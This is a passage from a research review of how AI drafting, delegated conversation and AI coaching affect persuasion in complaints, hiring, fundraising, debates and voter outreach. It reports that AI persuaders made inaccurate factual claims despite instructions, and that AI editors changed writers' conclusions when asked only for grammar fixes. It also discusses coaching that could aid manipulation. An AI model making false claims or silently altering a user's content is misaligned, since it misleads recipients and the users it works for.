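The researchers used a commercial detector to identify AI-written complaints and didn't ask these consumers whether they had used AI. They counted a complaint as AI-written if its score was at least 99% and as human-written if it was 5% or less. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met the AI threshold. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used another detection method on the same database and estimated 15.3% by August 2023 and about 17.7% after that. Even these higher estimates are probably too low, because the method can't reliably recognise AI text that people have heavily edited.

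The AI group in the complaints study is therefore mostly people who sent nearly raw AI output. People who rewrote an AI draft may be in the human group or in neither. If they benefited too, the comparison understates the gain. The detector could also wrongly flag a person's polished, formal prose, but it flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT existed, so that error is probably small.

#### The same facts in better prose

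Experiments avoid the selection problem and don't need a detector to identify AI text. Shin and colleagues took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional while keeping the facts the same. They asked 301 people to imagine handling complaints for a firm and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals. A second experiment, with 303 people who had worked in finance, gave nearly the same result.

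In a pilot study, complaints that had won money from real firms scored 0.53 points higher than complaints that had not. The 0.31-point gain from editing was more than half that difference, though the people judging the complaints were deciding how to spend hypothetical money.

In a third experiment, the edited versions were no longer than the originals, and the gain fell to 0.17 points, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.31. Some of the earlier effect may have come from length, but this experiment also used different complaints.

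These experiments isolate the effect of AI editing. The researchers prompted ChatGPT themselves and used what it returned, so consumers could not make the text better or worse. The results show that presentation alone can change a decision about money. A clearer complaint may help the handler see that the customer is right, and the firm then has no reason to object. But two customers with identical cases would get different treatment because one of them writes badly, and editing would also help weak cases.

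### Job applications

Hiring can show whether better writing misleads readers, because employers later find out how good the worker is. In 2021, before ChatGPT, an online job marketplace randomly gave half of its 480,948 new jobseekers software that flagged mistakes in their profiles and suggested improvements to spelling, grammar and style. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, report that this raised the chance of being hired by 8% (interval 3% to 13%), so a 10% chance would become 10.8%. The weakest writers' text improved most.

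Employers gave nearly identical ratings to workers who had the software's help and workers who did not, averaging 8.84 and 8.835 on a ten-point scale. This suggests the software wasn't tricking employers into hiring worse workers, although ratings on such sites tend to be generous, which could hide mild disappointment. The result is still good evidence that help with writing can persuade people by making true information easier to see. But the software corrected what people had written, and a tool that writes the whole application could work differently.

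In April 2023, the website Freelancer.com added an AI tool that wrote a cover letter to fit the job in one click. Workers could edit the letter or send it as it was. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compared workers whose membership plans included the tool with workers whose plans did not, before and after its launch. Access raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, but this estimate did not hold up well under further checks. Workers were also not randomly assigned to plans, and many in both groups may have been using AI anyway, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier.

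The effect on the market as a whole is clearer. Before the tool was introduced, employers were more likely to call back workers whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards, the link between matching and callbacks weakened by 52%, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters had taken effort, so they paid less attention to all of them and more to workers' past records. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring.

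So even if AI help benefits each user, it may not benefit users as a group. The only applicant with AI help may stand out. When everyone can use it, the letters persuade less, and a newcomer with no track record who writes a careful letter without AI may be worse off than before.

People who edited the AI's draft seemed to benefit more from it, though most sent the letter with little or no change. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of only about 0.44%. Editing may not be the cause, since workers probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them. Still, the result hints that people in most of these studies, who edited only lightly, could have gained more from the AI's help by editing more.

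### Asking for donations

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, paid people to write the most persuasive advertisement they could for the wildlife charity WWF, in English and in Spanish, either alone or with an AI assistant. Other people then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were similar whoever had written the text. There was moderate evidence that people writing alone raised less, and no sign that people writing with AI did, so any benefit from AI was small.

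Readers could not reliably tell which advertisements involved AI, but their guesses were correlated with how much they donated. Spanish-speaking women who thought they were reading an AI's work donated substantially less. In other groups the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Fundraisers may therefore lose money if donors suspect them of using AI, whether or not they did.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) found a clearer advantage, but for AI working alone. Each participant had a ten-cent bonus to keep or share among six cancer charities, each with a short social media post. In the first study, people with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. A post by GPT-4.5 received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and a human post received 12.7%. In the second study, ordinary writers competing for $10 prizes wrote the human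 posts, and the averages were 13.3% for AI posts and 10.5% for human posts.

These figures suggest what fundraisers might gain by posting unedited AI drafts instead of their own text. The second study is also relevant to the worry about the British writers, because AI kept its advantage over people who were trying to persuade and had a reason to. But all six charities drew on the same ten cents. Part of what the AI posts won may have come from the other charities rather than from the donors' own share, and a fundraiser whose rivals all use AI might see little of that gain.

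### More extreme or more neutral?

AI made the British writers seem more extreme, but Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 use a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it lightly or refused to use it for the essay. The rest had it write much of the text, and their essays were neutral 68.9% more often than those of people without AI.

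The difference probably comes from what the model was given. In the British study, it always received a position, even if that was only a number, and had to express it. Given a rating of 70 out of 100 for a policy, a model tends to write a paragraph in favour and leave out the doubts that kept the rating from being higher. The American participants had an open question and could ask the chatbot about it before settling on an answer. Chatbots tend to respond to such questions by covering both sides, so participants who kept that text handed in essays that took neither side.

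The two studies also used different measures. Röttger and colleagues asked people how extreme a writer seemed, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues had another AI model sort essays into for, against and neutral. The American result is weaker evidence because participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. People with no strong view about money and happiness may have been the ones who let it write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays anyway.

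Abdulhai and colleagues also gave AI models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each, and asked for revisions. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models sometimes changed the writer's conclusion. Their revisions tended to shift the essays towards support for self-driving cars. When the students revised their own essays, their changes were smaller and went in many directions.

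How people ask AI for help can affect how persuasive their text is. If they give it a clear position, they will probably get a more forceful version of it, but if they give it only a topic, they may get a balanced essay that persuades nobody. Those who ask for light corrections should check that the essay still argues for the same thing.

### Effects on the writer's own opinion

An AI's draft may also persuade the person who asked for it. Summarising earlier experiments, Bai and colleagues report that AI autocomplete suggestions can shift both what people write and what they privately think about political and social questions, often without their noticing.

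This makes one of the British findings harder to interpret. When writers preferred the AI's paragraph, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Perhaps the AI had expressed what they already thought, or perhaps they had read a fluent paragraph and come to agree with it. The first explanation can't fully account for the result, because readers of the AI versions formed a less accurate picture of the writers, judged by what the writers had reported about themselves.

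If an AI's draft does change the writer's mind, the writer can send it sincerely. A company whose writing assistant favored one side of an issue could influence many readers through people who believed what they sent.

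## How do language models compare with people in debates and arguments?

In text conversations with strangers, the best language models are now more persuasive than people, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Studies of older models mostly found little difference. All of this research tests AI acting alone, so the gap between an AI and a person is roughly how much persuasiveness that person would gain by letting the AI handle the conversation.

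This is only a rough guide, because in these experiments the researchers wrote the AI's instructions. Someone who writes worse ones might gain less.

### From defeat to a draw

Early AI systems lost to expert debaters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. On average, AI and people did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. Given the date, most of those experiments presumably tested systems much cruder than today's chatbots.

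Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared language models directly with people, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a difference of 0.4 points, which is too small to notice.

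The results behind this average vary widely, and about three quarters of the variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the variation could be explained by the language model used, the topic, or whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message. None of these explained it alone, but a statistical model that combined all three accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. Format had the largest effect. Compared with people, AI did 0.49 standard deviations better in conversations than in single messages.

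That finding is tentative because the statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so it can easily fit coincidences, as Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn. One of the six estimates implies that GPT-3 models have a bigger advantage over people than GPT-4 models do, which is hard to believe. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested formats against each other in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, and found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

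The earliest studies in the meta-analysis tended to find AI slightly less persuasive than people, and later ones raised the average difference to zero. Better models could explain this change, but the later studies also used conversations more often. Because the studies differ so much, a campaign can't infer much from the average about what it would gain from delegating to a particular model today.

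### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Two of the 12 comparisons come from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), who had 900 Americans debate online against either another participant or GPT-4. Software gave each pair a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and told each debater which side to take. The debaters had four minutes to make their case, three to reply to the other side and three to conclude. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

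In some debates, the opponent could also see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who didn't have this information.

| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
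| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% figure is an increase in odds, not in the number of people who changed their minds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, in this case that a participant finishes the debate above a given point on the agreement scale. If half of the participants who faced a person finished above that point, their odds would be 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81% gives 1.81 to 1, which means 64% of those who faced GPT-4 would finish above it. If the starting figure were 20%, it would rise to 31%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved participants 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a person did, or about 9% of the distance from one end to the other.

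Some of that lead arose because participants who debated the other three kinds of opponent tended to finish more convinced of the side they had been told to argue for. Having to defend a position may strengthen people's support for it, which would make them harder to persuade in debates like these.

#### Did the personal data help?

The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The odds of persuasion were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may not have helped.

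Both rows of the table compare GPT-4 with people. The interval excludes zero for GPT-4 with the data and includes zero for GPT-4 without it, but that doesn't show that the two versions differ from each other. With about 150 debates for each version, the experiment was too small to tell whether they do.

Other experiments suggest that the benefit of tailoring is small. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones, and an experiment with Polish voters, described below, had a similar result. Someone who delegates to an AI that knows nothing about the recipient probably doesn't lose much persuasiveness.

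#### Handicaps on both sides

The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more. That could be why GPT-4 without personal data had no clear lead, since much of the advantage of later AI systems seems to come from how much they write.

The people were also at a disadvantage, because they had only a few minutes to write and some had to defend a view they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked the second problem by counting only debates in which the opponent argued for something they already believed. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, but the interval was wide, from 6% to 367%, because so few debates were left.

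### Conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters' choice of candidate, which is hard to change. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans each chatted with an AI that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers instructed the AI to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

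In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale when it focused on policy, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The researchers then ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The researchers' explanation in the study's *Peer Review File* (2025) is that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, so a few more facts made less difference.

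These experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show that AI is more persuasive than people in conversation. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as about four times the effect of traditional ads from the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that the ads moved people by about one point. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers call their effects "not that much larger" than those of ads, particularly in the United States. Both descriptions are fair, since a 3.9-point shift is still fairly small.

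A campaign also can't simply replace ads with chatbot conversations, because an ad can reach people who never asked to see it, while a conversation needs a voter willing to exchange several messages. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that real voters hear competing messages and can ignore any of them. They also report that about a third of the effect on American voters remained a month later.

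The Polish experiment is useful for judging delegation because the researchers varied the AI's instructions. One version was told which candidate to support but given no advice on how to persuade. The estimated difference from the version with detailed instructions was −1.8 points (interval −6.3 to +2.7). So an ordinary user may not need any skill at instructing an AI, though the experiment could have missed a loss of several points. A version that did not tailor its arguments to the voter also did about as well as the original, but one that had to avoid facts did much worse.

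Some of those factual claims were inaccurate. In all three countries, AI arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told it to stick to facts. A campaign that uses AI to talk to voters becomes responsible for claims that nobody on its staff has read.

### Laypeople, champions and canvassers

The strongest comparison with people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who looked for human persuaders who could beat AI. Their first and third studies used the method described earlier and covered ten UK policy proposals. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

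| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 pp |

The laypeople came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The tournament winners were also laypeople, but they had gained practice in a four-round online persuasion contest. The elite debaters each had about five practice conversations with real recipients, lasting about an hour and a half in total. Neither the tournament winners nor the debaters learned how much they had changed anyone's views, although the winners knew they had advanced.

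The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance. Across the experiments, the researchers let experts choose their issues and research them beforehand, and offered £1,000 cash bonuses, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the people lost.

Skill clearly helped, but the elite debaters were only 3.6 pp closer to the AI than the random laypeople were, which is less than half of the laypeople's gap. As with drafting help, the least skilled people have the most to gain from delegating the conversation to the AI. The AI moved recipients by about 14 pp on average in the first two studies, so a random layperson who delegated would have more than doubled their effect. Even the debaters would have gained far more from delegation than from coaching, which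 may have added 1 pp to their effect.

The canvassers' result is more surprising because they trailed the AI by about as much as the tournament winners did, even though the winners were amateurs. The canvassers moved recipients by 6.9 percentage points compared with the control group. Perhaps canvassers learn to read faces and adjust their tone of voice, which help little when typing to a stranger.

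#### Could an exceptional person win?

Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI, so the group averages don't seem to hide a few brilliant persuaders. People within each group seemed to differ very little in ability, and the researchers couldn't detect any differences among the elite debaters. However, the debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first study, which is too few to measure one person's ability precisely. Some people may be able to beat the AI, but they are probably rare even among champions.

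The AI also persuaded people who initially opposed the position. Among them, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The results give no sign that the human persuaders fell behind the AI because they relied on facts when another approach would have worked better. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the recipient's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 percentage points. Persuaders chose their own approach, so this doesn't prove that stories and facts work equally well.

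#### Why earlier studies found a draw

Better models are the obvious reason AI won here after only tying with people in so many earlier studies, but freedom to write at length may matter as much. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it lost its lead. The earlier studies often had similar limits, though they weren't designed to test them. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at a time, and five of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages of under 200 words.

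### Asking for real money

Recipients lose no money by changing a rating, so in their fourth study Hackenburg and colleagues asked for donations. Each recipient had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI, a canvasser or a control chatbot. The researchers chose this charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023.

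Recipients who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group (interval 1.5p to 11.6p), and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more (16.6p to 26.0p). The AI's lead was 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). The researchers correctly describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p.

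Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of recipients who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was about 13p higher.

People asked to donate rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional fundraisers. They also scored it higher on all seven persuasive methods the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to explaining what a donation achieves. These uniformly higher scores suggest that people who had decided to give looked back on the whole conversation favourably, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did better.

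The main reason for caution is that the request was small. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than giving from a bank account, and the firm's real donors to Save the Children had given about £36 each on average. The canvassers' experience may be most valuable with larger requests, where people have more objections. An AI might also handle those objections well, but this experiment didn't test that.

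It also matters that the AI had different instructions from those in the other studies. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information work well for changing attitudes but are less effective at getting people to take political action. So the researchers told the AI to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. The Polish result suggests that simple instructions are enough when users want agreement, but they may not be enough when users want someone to act.

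### Conditions that favoured the AI

All of these contests took place in writing. An AI can send 300 words at once for the recipient to skim, but reading them aloud would take about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. In speech, human persuaders could also use their voices and, in person, their facial expressions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this would help them much, because earlier experiments found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But those experiments compared recorded messages, and a face-to-face conversation may be different.

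Some of the rules slowed human persuaders down by stopping them from pasting in text or typing before the recipient had replied, but a real fundraiser working by text message could keep answers ready for the usual objections. The language model's measured lead may therefore be larger than it would be against a well-prepared professional.

The recipients were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. AI kept its lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, so the lead doesn't depend on one type of participant. People who would never join such a study could still react differently, and getting them to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them.

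Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell recipients which partners were AI. Doing so might not have changed the results much, since Lin and colleagues told voters they were talking to an AI and it still persuaded them. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants who thought their opponent was an AI shifted further towards the opponent's side than those who thought it was a person. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

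The choice of subject probably matters more. Most people know little about most policy proposals, so an AI instructed to supply information can tell them a lot that they don't know. It may be much less help to a father who wants his estranged daughter to come home for Christmas. She already knows the relevant facts and wants to know whether he means what he says. He could lose the argument if she discovered that he had left the conversation to a chatbot. The experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI might not be more persuasive than someone the recipient already trusts.

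## Does coaching by AI make people better persuaders?

Coaching by AI can improve how people write, bargain and listen, but there is much less evidence that it helps them change other people's minds. The most direct test, with the elite debaters who had lost to AI, found a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

### The debaters' second attempt

The debaters had an average of 8.9 years of competitive experience, but they had received no feedback during their first contest with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 43 who returned a coaching tool that provided it. Each debater could reread their old conversations, see how far each recipient's views had shifted, and see what the AI would have said in their place. They also typically held about five practice conversations with the AI. After eight hours of coaching, they competed again for the same prizes.

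They had clearly learned something, because their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Yet they gained only the 1.0 pp mentioned earlier (interval −0.5 to +2.5).

The 54% increase amounts to only 1.6 extra claims per conversation. The debaters went from about three claims to between four and five, while the AI made about 37. Players of board games have improved by studying AI that beats them, but a debater can't copy an AI's long, instant replies the way a Go player can copy its moves. Without its advantage in speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to +1.6), so they may have had little left to learn from it that a person could use.

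The result makes a large gain from this coaching unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude a gain of 2.5 pp. In the same study, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 pp before coaching, so a gain of that size would have closed less than half of the gap. It would still have been well worth having for people whose usual effect was 8.3 pp.

The experiment also compared the same debaters before and after coaching, and no debaters returned without coaching, so it can't separate the effect of coaching from other reasons they might have changed. Each had held about 20 conversations in the first study, and that experience alone might have improved them, in which case the coaching added less than 1.0 pp.

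Coaching may have helped the debaters more than the 1.0 pp rise in their effect suggests. The AI's lead over them shrank by 1.9 pp, to 4.1 pp, so the AI itself seems to have done about 0.9 pp worse the second time. The new recipients may have been harder to persuade, which would also have held down the debaters' effect, but the difference could easily be chance.

### Learning to write from AI examples

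*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can learn from AI and keep what they learned. Its 2,238 participants received a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it instantly, while others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

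People who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The advantage was just as large a day later.

An AI model rated the letters on how well they followed the five principles. The practice tool applied the same principles, so it may have taught people exactly what the ratings measured. The researchers therefore also showed pairs of letters to human readers and asked which applicant they would be more likely to interview. Readers chose a letter 54% of the time when its writer had practised with AI, 50% when the writer had practised alone and 47% when the writer had not practised. This comes closer to measuring persuasion, but the effect is small and the readers were not making real hiring decisions.

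In a later experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten learned as much as people who used the tool. A teacher could hand out the same example on paper. But good examples may be hard to find, since people who searched Google for examples and tips learned less than people who used the AI. The AI group also scored slightly higher than people who got feedback from professional editors, but readers were equally likely to choose writers from either group for an interview.

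Practice with AI doesn't always help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies from several fields that found people who practised with unrestricted AI help later did worse without it than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked the AI for help made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for that effort and their starting ability.

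Lira and colleagues suggest that writing might be different because a finished letter shows what makes it good, whereas the answer to a maths problem often doesn't show how to find it. Conversation probably falls in between. A debater can see that the AI's reply is better than their own, but still has to recognise when to use a similar one.

Other writing studies mostly measure the quality of a text, which is weak evidence of whether it would persuade anyone. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial with 354 economics students, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave feedback that led to better revised essays. But the students had the feedback in front of them as they revised, so the trial doesn't show that they became better writers. *iRULER* (2026) tested whether skill carried over to later writing, and found that more did when AI feedback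 followed an explicit scoring guide than when it was ordinary text. Both groups had AI feedback, so the study doesn't show how either would compare with people who had none.

How students use an AI writing tool may matter more than whether they have one. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) describes a classroom where students who kept regenerating AI drafts wrote weaker arguments, while those who used the tool's prompts to develop an argument wrote stronger ones. However, the students chose how to use the tool, and those already struggling may have relied more on the drafts.

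### Practising negotiation and debate

Negotiation is a better test of persuasion than essay writing because a negotiator gets only what the other side agrees to. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) had 374 people bargain with a chatbot over a used car. Some then received feedback from ACE, an AI coach that looks for eight mistakes business-school instructors teach students to avoid, such as making a weak counteroffer or giving no reason for a price. Others received general AI feedback or none. Everyone then bargained over a summer sublet without help. Participants were always the buyer, so lower prices are better.

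| Feedback after the first negotiation | Car | Sublet |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,948 | $7,827 |
| General AI feedback | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| ACE | $12,891 | $7,528 |

People coached by ACE paid $299 (about 4%) less for the sublet than people without feedback. Based on the spread of prices, the 95% interval is roughly $160 to $440. The first negotiation was over a car, so the people ACE coached had learned more than how to buy that car. But both negotiations took place in one session of about 40 minutes, so the gain may not last.

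The seller was also a chatbot both times, and bargaining well with a chatbot may not carry over to people. Shea and colleagues note that language models tend to be agreeable, and they had to adjust theirs repeatedly during the conversation to stop it conceding too early. *Rehearsal* (2023), which describes an AI system for practising arguments, similarly reports that an ordinary model playing an angry roommate or colleague soon starts offering solutions, even if the user hasn't tried to resolve the dispute. Someone who practises with a model that gives in so easily could learn tactics that fail against anyone more stubborn.

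*Rehearsal* did include a test against a person. Forty people watched a video on resolving conflict, and half of them also practised with the AI. Each then had an argument over text chat with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in. Those who had practised used about twice as many cooperative strategies and 67% fewer competitive ones, such as threats. The study didn't measure whether they persuaded the researcher, which would have meant little because the researcher was playing a part.

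Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, measured only how prepared people felt. They gave 267 people either a specialised AI coach called Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT did, but people found the handbook easier to use and felt more empowered by it. According to *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), people wanted an overview before specific advice, but Trucey gave advice a piece at a time. Less fear might lead someone to ask for a pay rise who otherwise wouldn't, but the study doesn't show whether they would get it.

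Business schools have begun using AI to coach negotiation without waiting for stronger evidence that it works. ASU News' *AI is transforming negotiation training for the next global leaders* (2025) describes a tool at the Thunderbird school that bargains with students aloud and tracks their concessions and changes of tone.

There is even less evidence on debate training. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) notes that few studies have looked at how language models could help students prepare. *LLMs as Debate Partners* (2024) reports that debates with its AI system scored better than debates without AI, but only five people took part in the debates without AI. The study also scored debates while people were using the system, so its results are weak evidence of how well anyone would argue afterwards.

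### Practice without feedback

Practice alone seems to achieve little. In the bargaining experiment, people who negotiated twice without feedback did not significantly improve. Louie and Yang (2025) found something similar in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, a study of 94 novice counsellors who practised on simulated clients. Those who also received AI feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said, while those who only practised did not and became less empathetic.

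Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, in which 968 Americans tried to comfort an AI playing someone with a problem such as losing a job. They did this in three short text conversations, and some received comments from an AI coach after a conversation. Of those coached, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of people who watched two short training videos and 2.9% of people who got neither.

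Another AI model scored the conversations on behaviours the coach had encouraged, such as acknowledging feelings and not giving unwanted advice. Human raters in a follow-up also tended to find the higher-scoring conversations more empathetic. The gains appeared within the same session, in conversations where participants comforted a simulated person.

The debaters had plenty of feedback and still gained little. One possible reason is that their tool mainly showed them how each conversation turned out and what the AI would have said, while ACE identified specific mistakes and explained how to fix them. Another is that champion debaters make fewer mistakes that a coach could fix.

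### Would beginners gain more?

Beginners have more room to improve. Coaching that made a random layperson as persuasive as an elite debater would add 3.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't coach any laypeople, so their study can't show how much of that gain is achievable.

Weak writers gain the most from drafting help. Cui and colleagues found that the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com improved the fit between letter and job most for workers who had been worst at tailoring their letters. But the tool wrote the letter for them. People who are coached have to understand and remember the advice, which may be harder for beginners. Lira and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of practising with AI depended on how well people wrote at the start.

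Beginners can benefit less than others from AI sales coaching. In *Coaching Sales Agents?*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 429 sales agents to a human coach or an AI coach, an older kind of system that analysed agents' conversations with customers. Compared with the human coach, the AI helped middle-ranked agents the most. The weakest agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and the best disliked taking advice from a machine. Another 100 low-ranked agents improved substantially when the researchers limited the feedback.

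Apart from the study of debaters, this is the only coaching study in which success depended on real people's decisions, since the agents had to sell to customers. However, it tests AI coaching against human coaching, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no coaching.

### Help while the conversation is going on

Some tools called coaches give advice during the conversation. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested one in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game the AI suggested offers, in another it commented on a player's offer before they sent it, and in a third it could make the offers itself. Players decided each turn whether to use the help.

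Only the version that could act for players clearly increased the group's total gains. The AI's proposals were better than people's in all three games, but players who had the final say often changed or ignored them. Even so, 44% of players liked the advising version best, and only 19% preferred to delegate.

The game had no unaided round afterwards, so it measured how well players did with the tool, not what they learned. It also rewarded finding trades that benefit both sides, which takes less persuasion than getting someone to accept a worse deal. Still, the results suggest that live advice may help persuaders much less than letting the AI act for them, even when the same AI does both.

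### Could the same coaching teach manipulation?

None of these studies gave learners a manipulative task, so they provide no direct evidence on whether coaching makes people better at manipulating others.

ACE's advice on closing a deal comes closest to manipulation. To make the seller more committed to the agreement, ACE tells buyers to finish by praising the seller's bargaining or listing their own concessions, and never to celebrate or imply that they got the better deal. Keeping quiet about a bargain is ordinary discretion, but a buyer who praises the seller's skill while privately thinking he bargained badly is trying to give him a false belief. On Noggle's account, that is trickery, although it involves none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count. The researchers who tested ACE compared prices, how long buyers negotiated and how much buyers felt they had improved. These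 measures don't show whether buyers learned to praise sellers insincerely.

Training in empathy could also help a manipulator. Kumar and colleagues found no relation between how empathetic people said they were and how well they expressed empathy. If feeling empathy and expressing it are separate, a person can learn to sound caring without caring. That would help an awkward friend who means well, but it would also help a romance scammer. The scammer could practise on innocent scenarios and then work without the AI, which would never receive a deceptive request to refuse.

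## Why are AI arguments persuasive, and does accuracy suffer?

AI arguments seem to persuade mainly because they contain many factual claims. In the most persuasive versions, more of those claims tend to be wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI acting alone, but anyone who has AI draft their arguments or argue for them would pass on the same claims.

### The slowed-down AI

Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down by making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to an average of about 55 words. This version only tied with the coached debaters, and it was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the AI at full speed (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Recipients talked to both versions for about the same number of turns, so the drop in persuasiveness wasn't due to people ending the slower conversations early.

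The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation (claim density) fell from about 37 to about 12. Consistent with this, recipients' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice the drop in their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood. Recipients also found the slow AI more human-like, but this evidently didn't make up for the missing information.

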